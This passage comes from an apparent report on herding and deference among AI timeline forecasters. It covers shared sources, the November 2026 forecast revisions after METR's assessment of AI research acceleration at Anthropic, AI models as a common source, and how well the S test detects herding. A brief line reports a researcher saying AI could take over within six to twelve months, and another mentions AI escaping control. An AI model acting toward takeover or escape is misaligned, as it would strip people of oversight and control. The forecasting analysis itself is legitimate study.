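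Even if Carol copied her 10% from Ann, their growth forecasts would still differ by 0.6 points. Disagreement about growth is therefore not evidence that experts formed their views of AI progress independently. Karger and colleagues' respondents had seen LEAP's preliminary averages and could likewise have deferred to them on AI progress.

The smaller disagreement about progress does not prove copying either, because everyone can look up the same benchmark results. Nobody has yet observed an economy with AI that outperforms every human freelancer, so economists have to forecast its effects using their own models, and their forecasts can differ more. Those differences may still follow schools of thought, with many economists relying on the same few models of growth.

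The effective number of independent forecasts can vary between questions, even within the same panel. If a shared error about the pace of AI dominates their individual errors, a hundred economists' forecasts of when a capability will arrive may be only as informative as a few independent ones. Their forecasts of its effect on wages or growth may be equivalent to considerably more.

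## Shared sources and deference among public AI forecasters

Outside formal surveys, people share AI timelines in conversations, podcasts and blog posts, often as a single year without saying where it came from. In the Effective Altruism Forum post *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke (2022) suspected that few people who quote a date have worked one out themselves. Clarke thought they treat one another's dates as independent when "all our knowledge about timelines stems from the same (e.g.) ten people".

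If that is right, the number of followers hardly matters. Suppose each follower repeats one source's date, and let w be the share of followers that a source has. The crowd's average is then a weighted average of the sources' dates. If the sources' errors are independent and equally large,

effective number = 1 / (sum of w² over all sources)

A crowd whose members each follow one of ten equally popular sources provides about as much information as ten independent forecasts. If 40% of people follow one source and the other nine sources share the rest equally, the crowd provides only as much as five, whether it contains a hundred people or a hundred thousand.

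Clarke expected people in this position to hold their dates too firmly because they would overestimate their evidence. A whole community could hear the same dates repeatedly and come to believe that it had more or less settled the question. People who talk to one another most could converge for no good reason, although Clarke added that it can be useful for different groups to plan for different dates. People might also trust the wrong sources, since nobody asks them to explain their choice.

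Clarke proposed that people say whom they are deferring to and how, and ask others to do the same. If someone got 2030 by spending half an hour putting numbers into another person's model without checking its assumptions, they should say all of that, not just "2030".

### Own impressions and borrowed dates

In a comment on Clarke's post, Emrik distinguished a person's independent impression from the view they hold after taking other people's opinions into account. The herding formula omits the independent impression, which we can call I. The honest forecast E includes what someone has sensibly learned from others, so E − I is the effect of deference, and F − E is the effect of herding or exaggeration. Asking forecasters for I would also identify sincere deferrers, whom the formula alone misses, because they would have no impression to report.

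Suppose a well-known writer forecasts 2030, while Ann, Bob and Carol's own impressions are 2040, 2050 and 2060. Each of the three moves halfway toward the writer, so they publish 2035, 2040 and 2045. The four published dates average 2037.5, whereas the four original impressions average 2045. The writer's opinion has a weight of 62.5% in the published average instead of 25%, and the dates span 15 years instead of 30. Nobody has been dishonest, but a reader who sees only the published dates cannot recover the original impressions.

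Impressions are hard to report accurately. Emrik pointed out that when a trusted person says AI is some number of years away for certain technical reasons, listeners may believe that the reasons persuaded them when they are really trusting the person. Selection also affects which arguments they hear, because people often specialize in a subject after accepting its main claims. Emrik's example was that 70% of philosophers of religion accept or lean towards theism, compared with 16% of all philosophers in the same survey.

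Geoffrey Miller, another commenter, described "anti-deference", in which people who worry about AI risk become more confident that advanced AI is near in reaction to a sceptic such as Gary Marcus. An analyst who took the sceptics' dates as the consensus would see this as anti-herding, although these people may be conforming to their own group.

In *Deference on AI timelines*, Clarke (2023) asked users of the forum and of LessWrong, a related site, whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most. The 91 respondents most often named themselves, meaning they relied on their own impressions, and Ajeya Cotra, whose model of AI timelines starts from estimates of the brain's computing power. Clarke had expected less variety among the other names and fewer people relying on their own impressions.

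The answers count somewhat against the claim about ten people, but the survey was a weak test of it. Clarke advertised it in the post about deference and let anyone respond, and people with views of their own may have been more likely to do so. Respondents also had to decide for themselves how much thought makes a borrowed view independent. Counting the names they gave can also overstate the number of independent sources. If 30 people follow Ann, 30 follow Bob and 30 follow Carol, the survey records three sources, even if Bob and Carol both got their dates from Ann.

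### When deference helps

Deference can still be the best policy for the person who defers. In a comment on Clarke's post, Evan Gaensbauer recalled that in 2018 more than a dozen people told him AI would soon reach a certain threshold, but almost none of them could explain why. When he pressed a couple of them, he traced the claim to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI company DeepMind, who turned out to be right about a year later. They did well to trust Hassabis, but their agreement added no independent evidence for his forecast.

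Deferring to a specialist can make each reader's forecast more accurate but the average of their forecasts less accurate. Suppose a specialist's dates are typically wrong by 10 years and an ordinary reader's by 20, with unrelated errors. By Pilgrim and Becker's formula, each reader should give the specialist's date 80% of the weight. If 100 readers all do this and publish the result, the average of their dates will typically be wrong by eight years, because it keeps most of the specialist's error. If they had published their own impressions instead, the average would typically be wrong by only two years.

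That comparison assumes that the readers' own errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, the average of the impressions will be wrong by about 11 years and the average of the deferring views by about 8.3, so deferring is better even for the group. The argument therefore depends on what non-specialists would base their impressions on. Little is lost when they follow a specialist if they would all extrapolate the same chart, but much is lost if they would bring knowledge from different fields. People who report both numbers don't have to choose, since others can average the impressions and use the deferring views for individual decisions.

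### The revisions of November 2026

A recent series of forecasts shows how hard it is to recognise deference from outside. On November 5, 2026, METR released its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included.

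In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) of the AI Futures Project reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had become only slightly shorter. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Less than three months later, on November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that it would probably arrive during 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. That moved even Kokotajlo's median forward by about a year or more. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

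Lifland and colleagues named METR's report as their biggest single source. They took it to mean that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast. This fits METR's two figures, a doubling and an 80% share of it due to AI, if the causes multiply together, since 2^0.8 is about 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. When they kept only the simulated futures that had an effect that large by then, the median date for the superhuman researcher became February 2027. The dates were later when they also required an effect of 1.2 in May, because this ruled out many of the fastest-growing futures. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

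The result is sensitive to METR's estimate. If the true acceleration is 1.4, the same calculation puts AI's contribution at 1.3, which would have been much less surprising. Lifland and colleagues warned that they had written the post quickly and might have made modelling errors, though they doubted these would change the main conclusions.

Other forecasters responded over the next two weeks. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, and *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Tom Davidson, who writes for the research group Forethought, published *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) and then a revised version. Karthik Tadepalli, whose earlier explainer had largely supported METR's findings, was less supportive in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli,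 2026).

| Date | Forecaster | Forecast or change | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 16 | Lifland and colleagues | Slightly earlier | New methods based on coding speed and revenue |
| November 9 | Mowshowitz | Minor changes only | Had already made major ones |
| November 10 | Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher probably in 2027 | Many sources, METR's report the biggest |
| November 12 | Davidson | "Strong" move towards earlier dates | AI is better at AI research than he had realised, and improving faster |
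| November 18 | Davidson | Still a strong move | The same, if one takes METR's report at face value |
| November 18 | Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 less than 50% likely, but not far below | Past data are noisy, and small changes in acceleration shift dates a lot |
| November 22 | Tadepalli | Superintelligence in 2027 unlikely | METR's findings leave other explanations open |

Mowshowitz also reports new forecasts from two prominent people. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said AI could take over within six to 12 months, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Patel had interviewed Christiano, so his forecast could reflect METR's evidence, Christiano's judgment or both.

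### New evidence or trust in METR?

METR's report was common information, and the reactions look partly like a sensible response to it. The forecasters moved by different amounts, and Mowshowitz, who already expected rapid progress, moved little. Davidson substantially changed his view of how soon AI would automate AI research, but only moderately changed his view of whether progress would then keep accelerating until it reached superintelligence. He thought the report ruled out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power would hold AI research back, but not the possibility that a shortage would do so later. Someone merely following the general mood would be less likely to draw such distinctions.

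But most readers could not check the evidence. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted more than half of what METR's team found most informative. Suppose two people both put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 at 20%, and would raise it to 70% if they knew that METR was right. One trusts METR completely and moves to 70%. The other sees a 40% chance that the hidden evidence would not have persuaded her, so she moves to 50%. They have read the same public figures, and their forecasts differ by 20 points only because one defers to METR more than the other.

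The later analyses also shared tools and data. Tadepalli and Cotra both used a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to work out how much AI had contributed. Lifland and colleagues included a model by Davidson among their methods and, like Todd, extrapolated Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI had automated. Todd described his result as "lining up with other methods". Cotra, whose name was one of the two most common answers in Clarke's survey, now works at METR. This overlap doesn't make the forecasts wrong, but the agreement on dates around 2027 depends heavily on measurements of one company, and if METR has overestimated the acceleration, many of the revisions are too large for the same reason.

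Tadepalli's change of mind shows how a borrowed number can support an analysis. Anthropic's staff had used emoji reactions in informal polls to report how much faster AI made their work, and the answers reached 12 times in October. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence. Tadepalli's explainer had shown that a sevenfold speed-up could account for most of the acceleration. On reflection, Tadepalli calculated that a company with such a speed-up should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. The 98% figure fits a rule in which making everyone s times as fast is worth having s² times as many people, since 1/7² is about 2%.

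OpenAI's researchers gave much lower answers. The median researcher there would give up 40% of the staff to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2, which by the same rule implies a speed-up of only 1.3 times, compared with seven. OpenAI asked about the gain over an older model rather than over having no AI, so the two figures are closer than they look, though still far apart.

Tadepalli also noted that METR had ruled out computing power for training models as the main cause, but not computing power for experiments. In Greenblatt's model, doubling computing power for experiments relative to its trend would speed up progress by a factor of 1.24. METR's 80% estimate leaves a factor of only about 1.15 for all causes other than AI, so extra computing power for experiments could exceed that by itself. Anthropic would have had good reason to run more experiments if AI had made its researchers more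 productive, but how far it did so is unknown.

### Should forecasters have moved earlier?

Mowshowitz argues that many of the November revisions corrected earlier mistakes. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing rapid acceleration for months. About six weeks before his first post, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz was surprised that so many people, including METR's own staff, found the result surprising.

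Forecasters had at least considered what the companies said. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examined Anthropic's forecast and predicted that events would clearly falsify it by mid-2027. A company may gain from claiming rapid progress, so forecasters could reasonably give such statements less weight than an outside evaluator's findings. Those who thought Anthropic would make the claim whether or not it was true should not have changed their forecasts because of it.

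Anthropic's public statements were also less informative than its private ones. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in August the company told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", which could mean 1.2 or 1.9. Anthropic's private central estimate was just below two, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models of mid-July may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The November revisions were therefore late relative to events inside the company, but less clearly late relative to what outsiders could know.

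Mowshowitz accepts that the data on public models alone were also consistent with a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace of progress. The data on unreleased models made that reading hard to maintain.

A series of revisions in the same direction is one sign of late correction, because a forecaster who has used all the available evidence should not know which way the next revision will go. The AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier in April, August and November 2026. This is weak evidence, because three revisions that were each equally likely to go either way would all go the same way a quarter of the time. Forecasters also move later, as Greenblatt did in August 2025 in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, partly because progress that year had not been unusually fast.

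Concern for reputation could also have delayed the correction. A forecaster who privately expected 2027 but feared looking foolish might have published 2029 and waited for a respected organisation to make the earlier date acceptable. METR's report would then have ended some herding, and the forecaster would have learned less from it than the revision suggests.

### Telling the explanations apart

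Researchers could test Mowshowitz's argument directly by taking the August version of the AI Futures Project's model and keeping only the simulated futures that match the 1.5-fold speed-up in Anthropic's September documentation. If this alone moved the median into 2027, most of the November revision was late. If the date barely moved, the revision came mainly from METR's higher and more credible estimate.

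Dated private forecasts would also help. If forecasters were already writing 2027 in their notes in October while still publishing 2029, they were herding. If they also wrote 2029 in their notes, they either were slow to absorb the evidence or had good reasons to discount it.

To separate deference to other forecasters from a response to METR, an analyst could compare people who wrote between November 5 and 10 with those who wrote after the AI Futures Project published its new forecast dates. If only the later writers' forecasts cluster around the project's dates, that would suggest copying. The comparison is imperfect because people who take longer may also read more carefully.

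Deference should also change forecasts on which the report has no bearing. As Tadepalli points out, METR studied whether AI speeds up AI research, not whether a superhuman AI researcher would soon lead to AI that outperforms experts in every field. People who doubt that step often argue that AI would need data that companies can collect only slowly. They could accept all of METR's findings and barely change their dates for superintelligence. If they moved those dates as much as everyone else did, they were probably following other forecasters.

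Forecasters' responses to contrary evidence provide a further check for deference. Someone who moved because of METR's estimate should move back if METR lowers it, while someone who followed the AI Futures Project may wait for the project to move first. In a small version of this test, Tadepalli took the answers from OpenAI's researchers and the strong results of Google's new Gemini models as evidence against a large effect of AI on progress at the leading companies. Tadepalli moved back in response and finds other people's reactions suspiciously one-sided.

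The evidence so far fits a mixture of explanations. METR's findings gave outsiders new information, but they had to take much of it on trust because of the redactions, and some of them could have changed their forecasts part of the way in September. The number of people who changed their forecasts afterwards adds very little evidence about whether METR is right. Their separate arguments about what would follow from a doubling are more useful. Even then, two people who both reach 80% after reading the report should not raise their estimates to 94% because they agree, as they could if they had started from even odds and had independent evidence.

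### AI models as a shared source

Forecasters now also ask AI models for help, so people who have never read one another share a source. Using models from different companies does little to prevent this, since Spiro found that the errors of three such models had an average correlation of 0.77.

If forecasters with independent errors each give a quarter of the weight to the same, equally accurate AI model, even a very large crowd is worth only ten independent forecasters. The result is the same if they all borrow from one famous person instead. If they use different models whose errors have a correlation of 0.77, the crowd is still worth only 13. The loss grows quickly with reliance on AI. If forecasters give the models half the weight, the crowd is worth two independent forecasters with a single model and 2.6 with different ones.

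It is uncertain whether the models' errors carry over into human forecasts in practice. Spiro compared Metaculus forecasts from before and after the release of ChatGPT, but the comparison was too small to settle the question, and ChatGPT was then much weaker than the models forecasters have today.

Analysis, as well as the final number, could influence forecasters. Tadepalli wrote the first review of METR's report in eight hours with the help of AI, and estimates that it would otherwise have taken a full working week. If several commentators ask similar models to interpret the same long report, they may overlook the same weakness, even if each chooses their own date. Nothing suggests that AI caused the problems Tadepalli later found in the review, but fast analysis leaves less time to find them.

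AI models are also trained on published forecasts. A forecaster who asks one when AI will reach some milestone may get a version of the survey median or of a famous writer's date. If she moves towards that answer and publishes the result, a later model may be trained on her forecast too. A few original estimates could circulate this way for years without anyone knowingly deferring to their authors.

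In Yiqun Wang's 2026 model, a shared AI signal speeds up herding but makes agreement less persuasive. An example with invented numbers shows how both can happen. Ann and Bob each say whether an AI milestone will arrive by 2035, without hearing the other's answer. Yes and no are initially equally likely, and each person's evidence is right 70% of the time. In one case, their evidence is always independent. In the other, each has a 50% chance of relying on the same AI model instead of their own research, and the model is also right 70% of the time.

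| | Independent evidence | Possible shared AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that Ann and Bob agree | 58% | 68.5% |
| Chance that they are right if they agree | 84% | 79% |
| Odds in favour of yes if both say yes | 5.4 to 1 | 3.8 to 1 |

Carol answers third and gets her evidence in the same way as Ann and Bob. If both have said yes, she should say yes even if her own evidence points to no, whether or not people may share an AI model. Cascades therefore begin after two answers more often when people may share a model, and they are more often wrong. They are also easier to break, because contrary evidence has to overcome odds of only 3.8 to 1.

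These lower odds help Carol only if she knows that Ann and Bob may have used the same model. If she assumes their evidence is independent, she will be too confident in their shared answer and too slow to abandon it. Clarke's proposal could be extended to this case by having forecasters report which AI model they consulted, what they thought before they asked it and how far its answer moved them.

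## What resolved AI forecasts can show

Most of the AI forecasts people quote concern dates decades away, so nobody can calculate their errors yet. Sarma and colleagues consider the lack of resolved forecasts (those with known outcomes) one of the field's main weaknesses. But many short-range forecasts have resolved since the start of 2025, and so has at least one long-range forecast, because AI reached the predicted milestone decades before most researchers expected.

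### The record so far

AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most were early in their careers, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Epoch AI later compared their median forecasts with what happened. In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked its numbers for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. The outcomes for LEAP come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* and from Todd, who also compares *AI 2027* with revenue in 2026. Revenue figures are annualised.

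| Forecasters | Question | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest respondents | RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 | Slightly low |
| AI Digest respondents | SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
| AI Digest respondents | Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% | Too low |
| AI Digest respondents | OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
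| AI Digest respondents | FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | Slightly low |
| AI Digest respondents | Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16bn | $30.4bn | Too low |
| AI Digest respondents | Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.625% | Too high |
| *AI 2027* | SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | Too high |
| *AI 2027* | OpenAI's revenue, 2025 | $18bn | About $20bn | Slightly low |
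| *AI 2027* | OpenAI's value reaches $500bn | June 2025 | October 2025 | Too early |
| *AI 2027* | Largest AI company's revenue, September 2026 | $38bn | About $65bn | Too low |
| LEAP experts | LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems), 2026 | 14% | At least 33% | Too low |
| Most LEAP panelists | Work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% | Too low |
| LEAP superforecasters | Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90bn | $100bn by July | Too low |
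| LEAP experts | AI solves or helps solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2027 | 10% chance | Happened in 2026 | Thought unlikely |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 | 2026 | 28 years late |

The last two rows concern the same milestone. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers and one of the Millennium Prize problems (Understanding AI, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The community behind the proof checker Lean certified the proof the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Todd reports that AI already appeared to have solved another Millennium Prize problem in September, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids. Either result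 puts the outcome in 2026. LEAP's experts did better than the researchers surveyed in 2024, but they also expected a longer wait, giving a 10% chance by 2027 and 60% by 2040 (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*).

One LEAP question that is still open is about METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete with 80% success. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that it had already reached 3.1 hours in May.

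Some forecasters expected too much progress. Five of the seven medians in AI Digest's survey were too low and two were too high, but seven coin tosses would split at least that unevenly 45% of the time. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress overall than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that real progress on its quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and later raised this to about 75%. Todd finds that mostly only company leaders expected too much, and that what they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

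Older forecasts more clearly underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers 38 resolved questions out of the 172 in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

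### Why missing on the same side is not evidence of copying

People who have never read one another's forecasts can still all be surprised by the same event. Suppose 100 researchers independently study a benchmark. Progress will continue either at its old pace, which would give a score of 30%, or at a newer, faster pace, which would give 70%. Both seem equally likely, so each researcher forecasts a score of about 50%, give or take five points for their own evidence. Whichever happens, nearly all of them will miss on the same side.

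Todd describes almost exactly this situation. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he set many of his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the faster one. The faster trend continued, and most of his wrong forecasts were too low. He also underestimated how quickly low benchmark scores can rise. On the curve that benchmark scores often follow, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. Anyone who extrapolated the scores in a straight line would have made the same mistake without copying him.

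Shared reasoning can also explain the miss on Cybench. Epoch AI read the explanations that a few dozen respondents gave and found that many expected companies to avoid reporting high scores, because a model that is good at hacking would attract scrutiny. Many people could have thought of this argument independently.

Herding may still have made some errors larger. Suppose researchers honestly expect a score of 50% on average, but the published consensus is 30% and they each move a quarter of the way towards it, so their average forecast is 45%. If the score turns out to be 70%, they miss by 25 points, 20 from surprise and five from herding. An analyst who sees only the 45% forecast and the 70% result can't tell this case from one in which the researchers honestly expected 45%.

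The same tournament forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology, which is evidence against a general tendency to expect too little change. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million tonnes among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts. Surprises specific to each technology explain the AI and climate errors more easily than general caution does, although herding towards an outdated consensus on each subject could also explain them.

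The median of the tournament participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation. If everyone had given the same forecast, the median would have been no better than any individual's, so some of their errors must have been independent. We can't infer from this whether the participants had also moved towards one another.

### How a one-sided surprise defeats the S test

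The S test averages the share of above-consensus forecasts that turn out too high and the share of below-consensus forecasts that turn out too low. Bernhardt and colleagues designed it so that a shock to all forecasters would not cause a false alarm, but if the shock is large enough, S is 0.5 for herders and exaggerators as well as for honest forecasters.

The next table shows five invented forecasts of a benchmark score, for which the published consensus is 40%. The columns show what the forecasters would report if they were honest, if they all moved halfway to the consensus (k = 0.5), and if they all exaggerated their distance from it by half (k = −0.5).

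| Invented forecaster | Honest | Herding | Exaggerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Bob | 30% | 35% | 25% |
| Carol | 46% | 43% | 49% |
| Dan | 52% | 46% | 58% |
| Erin | 60% | 50% | 70% |
| **S if the score is 80%** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **S if the score is 48%** | 0.83 | 0.67 | 1 |

If the score is 80%, every forecast in the table is too low. None of the three forecasts above the consensus is too high, so the first share is 0. Both forecasts below the consensus are too low, so the second share is 1. S is therefore 0.5 in every column, so the test cannot distinguish the three kinds of behaviour.

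A score of 48% lies within the range of the forecasts, and S now depends on how the forecasters behave. Ann and Bob are still too low, so the second share remains 1. Above the consensus, two of the three honest forecasts (Dan's and Erin's) are too high, compared with one of the herding forecasts and all three exaggerated ones. S is therefore lowest for the herders and highest for the exaggerators.

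Yet even the herders have an S above 0.5, which would normally suggest exaggeration. This is unavoidable with a single outcome. When the outcome is above the consensus, every forecast below the consensus is too low, so the second share is 1 and S is at least 0.5. As long as AI results keep exceeding the consensus, the same holds for any number of questions, and the S test cannot detect herding, however strong it is.

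To detect herding, the test needs some outcomes above the consensus and some below it. Suppose the consensus forecast is a score of 40% on each of two benchmarks, and the forecasters have good news about one and bad news about the other. For the first, their honest forecasts are 36%, 50%, 54%, 60% and 64%, and the actual score is 57%. For the second, they are 44%, 30%, 26%, 20% and 16%, and the actual score is 23%. Across both benchmarks, three of the five forecasts above the consensus are too high and three of the five below it are too low, so S is 0.6. If everyone instead moves halfway to the consensus, only one of the five forecasts above it is too high and only one of the five below it is too low, so S falls to 0.2.

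Inflation provides this kind of data because it often rises or falls unexpectedly. *Inflation Forecasts and Forecaster Herding* (Pierdzioch, Reid and Gupta, 2014) examined monthly forecasts for South Africa from 2000 to 2014. Of 1,426 forecasts above the previous month's consensus, 619 were too high, and of 1,234 below it, 481 were too low. That gives an S of 0.41, which indicates herding. S rose above 0.5 when calculated with the same month's consensus, but forecasters could not yet have known that consensus in full.

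The S test is also unsuitable for yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI will solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2027. The outcome counts as 0% or 100%, so it almost always lies outside the range of the forecasts. An analyst can use a regression on forecast errors instead. Suppose the consensus on such questions is usually 10% and one group of forecasters usually says 20%. If the events happen 30% of the time, those forecasters moved only half as far from the consensus as they should have, so k is 0.5. But reliably distinguishing a true rate of 30% from one of 20% takes about 140 unrelated questions.

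### Many forecasters, few outcomes

AI Digest's survey had 421 respondents but only seven numerical outcomes. Everyone who forecasts the same outcome faces the same surprise, and adding respondents does not average it out. The formula for the variance of a group's average error, with n forecasters whose errors have a correlation of r, applies to a single outcome. With M unrelated outcomes, the variance becomes

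σ²(r + (1 − r)/n) / M

If r is 0.5 and there are seven outcomes, increasing the number of forecasters from ten to 421 lowers the standard error by less than 5%. Keeping ten forecasters but increasing the number of outcomes from seven to 28 halves it.

The small number of resolved outcomes severely weakens the S test. A cautious analyst might count each outcome as one observation, because news can push nearly all forecasts of an outcome to the same side of the consensus. The South African data cover about 170 months, which would give S a standard error of about 0.04, so a value of 0.41 would still be significant. Allayioti and Garratt had up to 372 months of data for a single currency. With seven outcomes, the standard error would be about 0.19, and S would have to be below about 0.13 or above about 0.87 to be significant.

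Related benchmarks provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated ones. Epoch AI observes that scores on the five benchmarks in AI Digest's survey tend to rise together, perhaps because they all depend on the same general ability. A better training method could then surprise forecasters on all five. If those surprises had a correlation of 0.6, the five benchmarks would provide as much evidence as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.6), or about 1.5, unrelated ones. The true correlation is unknown, but it cannot be perfect, because respondents overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified and underestimated them on Cybench.

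The 16 rows in the record overlap in the same way. Four concern AI companies' revenue, two concern SWE-bench Verified and two concern the same mathematical milestone. More than a thousand researchers contributed to the 2054 median for that milestone, but it is a single event, so it provides only one test of their forecasts.

Some outcomes are also coarse or disputed. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's article pointed out that the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro had only 15 problems. When the survey opened, the best models had each solved one, for a combined total of three. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then solved five, which raised the top score from 7% to 33% but added only two problems to the combined total. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%. The experts' forecast of 14% was too low by any of these measures, but it is less certain how badly they misjudged AI's progress.

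In a podcast, Nate Silver predicted that AI would take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one to two, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that the institute announced in July 2026 that AI had probably matched skilled humans on the institute's own benchmark. Cowen's forecast was clearly closer. But "matched" here means that the institute found no statistically significant difference, and whether it can detect one depends partly on the number of questions.

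*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a similar tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems on the forecasting website Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question (p = 0.935). These figures imply a standard error of about 3.2 points, so a true lead of six points for either side would also fit the data. Four of the professionals still beat every individual AI system.

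### What more and better questions would add

Short-range questions are the most direct way to get many outcomes quickly. Sarma and colleagues recommend forecasting tournaments on intermediate milestones. For a herding test, a hundred questions about unrelated subjects, with deadlines spread over several years, would be far more useful than a hundred benchmarks that resolve on the same day, because one unexpectedly good model could determine most of the benchmark results at once.

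Asking for a full probability distribution also helps. A researcher whose median was 2054 might have given a solution by 2026 a 1% chance or a 15% chance, and the 1% forecast would be a much worse miss. Some of AI Digest's respondents gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. When Epoch AI's figures are pooled, about 77% of 906 ranges contained it, although only 58% of the revenue ranges did. These respondents were therefore not greatly overconfident overall, even though many of their central forecasts were wrong. However, the 906 ranges cover only seven outcomes.

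Outcomes are more likely to fall within the range of the forecasts if the panel includes both people who expect very fast progress and people who expect very slow progress. Analysts cannot get the same benefit by discarding questions whose outcomes fell outside the range. In the questions that remain, the highest forecast is always too high and the lowest always too low, which pushes S upwards and makes honest forecasters look like exaggerators. It also helps to avoid benchmarks near their maximum score, where results have little room to exceed forecasts.

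### Why this cannot validate forecasts of extinction

In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero. The most accurate participants were not consistently more or less worried than the others. Only 38 questions had resolved, so the institute may have missed a modest relationship, but these results give no reason to favor either the higher or the lower estimates of extinction risk.

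Accuracy on benchmark forecasts does not show whose timelines are right. Epoch AI compared AI Digest respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with those who expected it later. Those with later timelines forecast the benchmarks slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. A forecaster can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still think that benchmarks are weak evidence of when AI will replace human workers.

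Forecasts of extinction also depend on how people will use AI, whether it will escape their control and how governments will respond. AI Digest's survey came closest to testing forecasts of these when it asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its models. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high, and it did. But this rating measures what a model could help someone do, not whether anyone will do it or how many people would die.

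Measuring herding on short-range questions would not solve this problem either, because a k of zero for benchmarks does not imply a k of zero for extinction. A forecaster can report honestly on benchmarks, where errors soon become public, and still stay close to colleagues' estimates on extinction, where nobody can prove those estimates wrong for decades.

Some of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%, so a yes would be nine times as likely on the experts' view. That result would be good evidence that the experts had better judged the speed of AI progress, but not its danger.

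Extinction forecasts have almost no usable outcomes. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to score them. The tournament's median AI expert gave humanity a 97% chance of surviving AI until 2100, and its median superforecaster gave 99.62%. Survival would therefore raise the odds in favour of the superforecasters' figure by a factor of only 1.027. It would take about 86 independent outcomes of this kind, rather than the one that will be available, to shift the odds by a factor of ten.

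## How to build a survey that can detect copying

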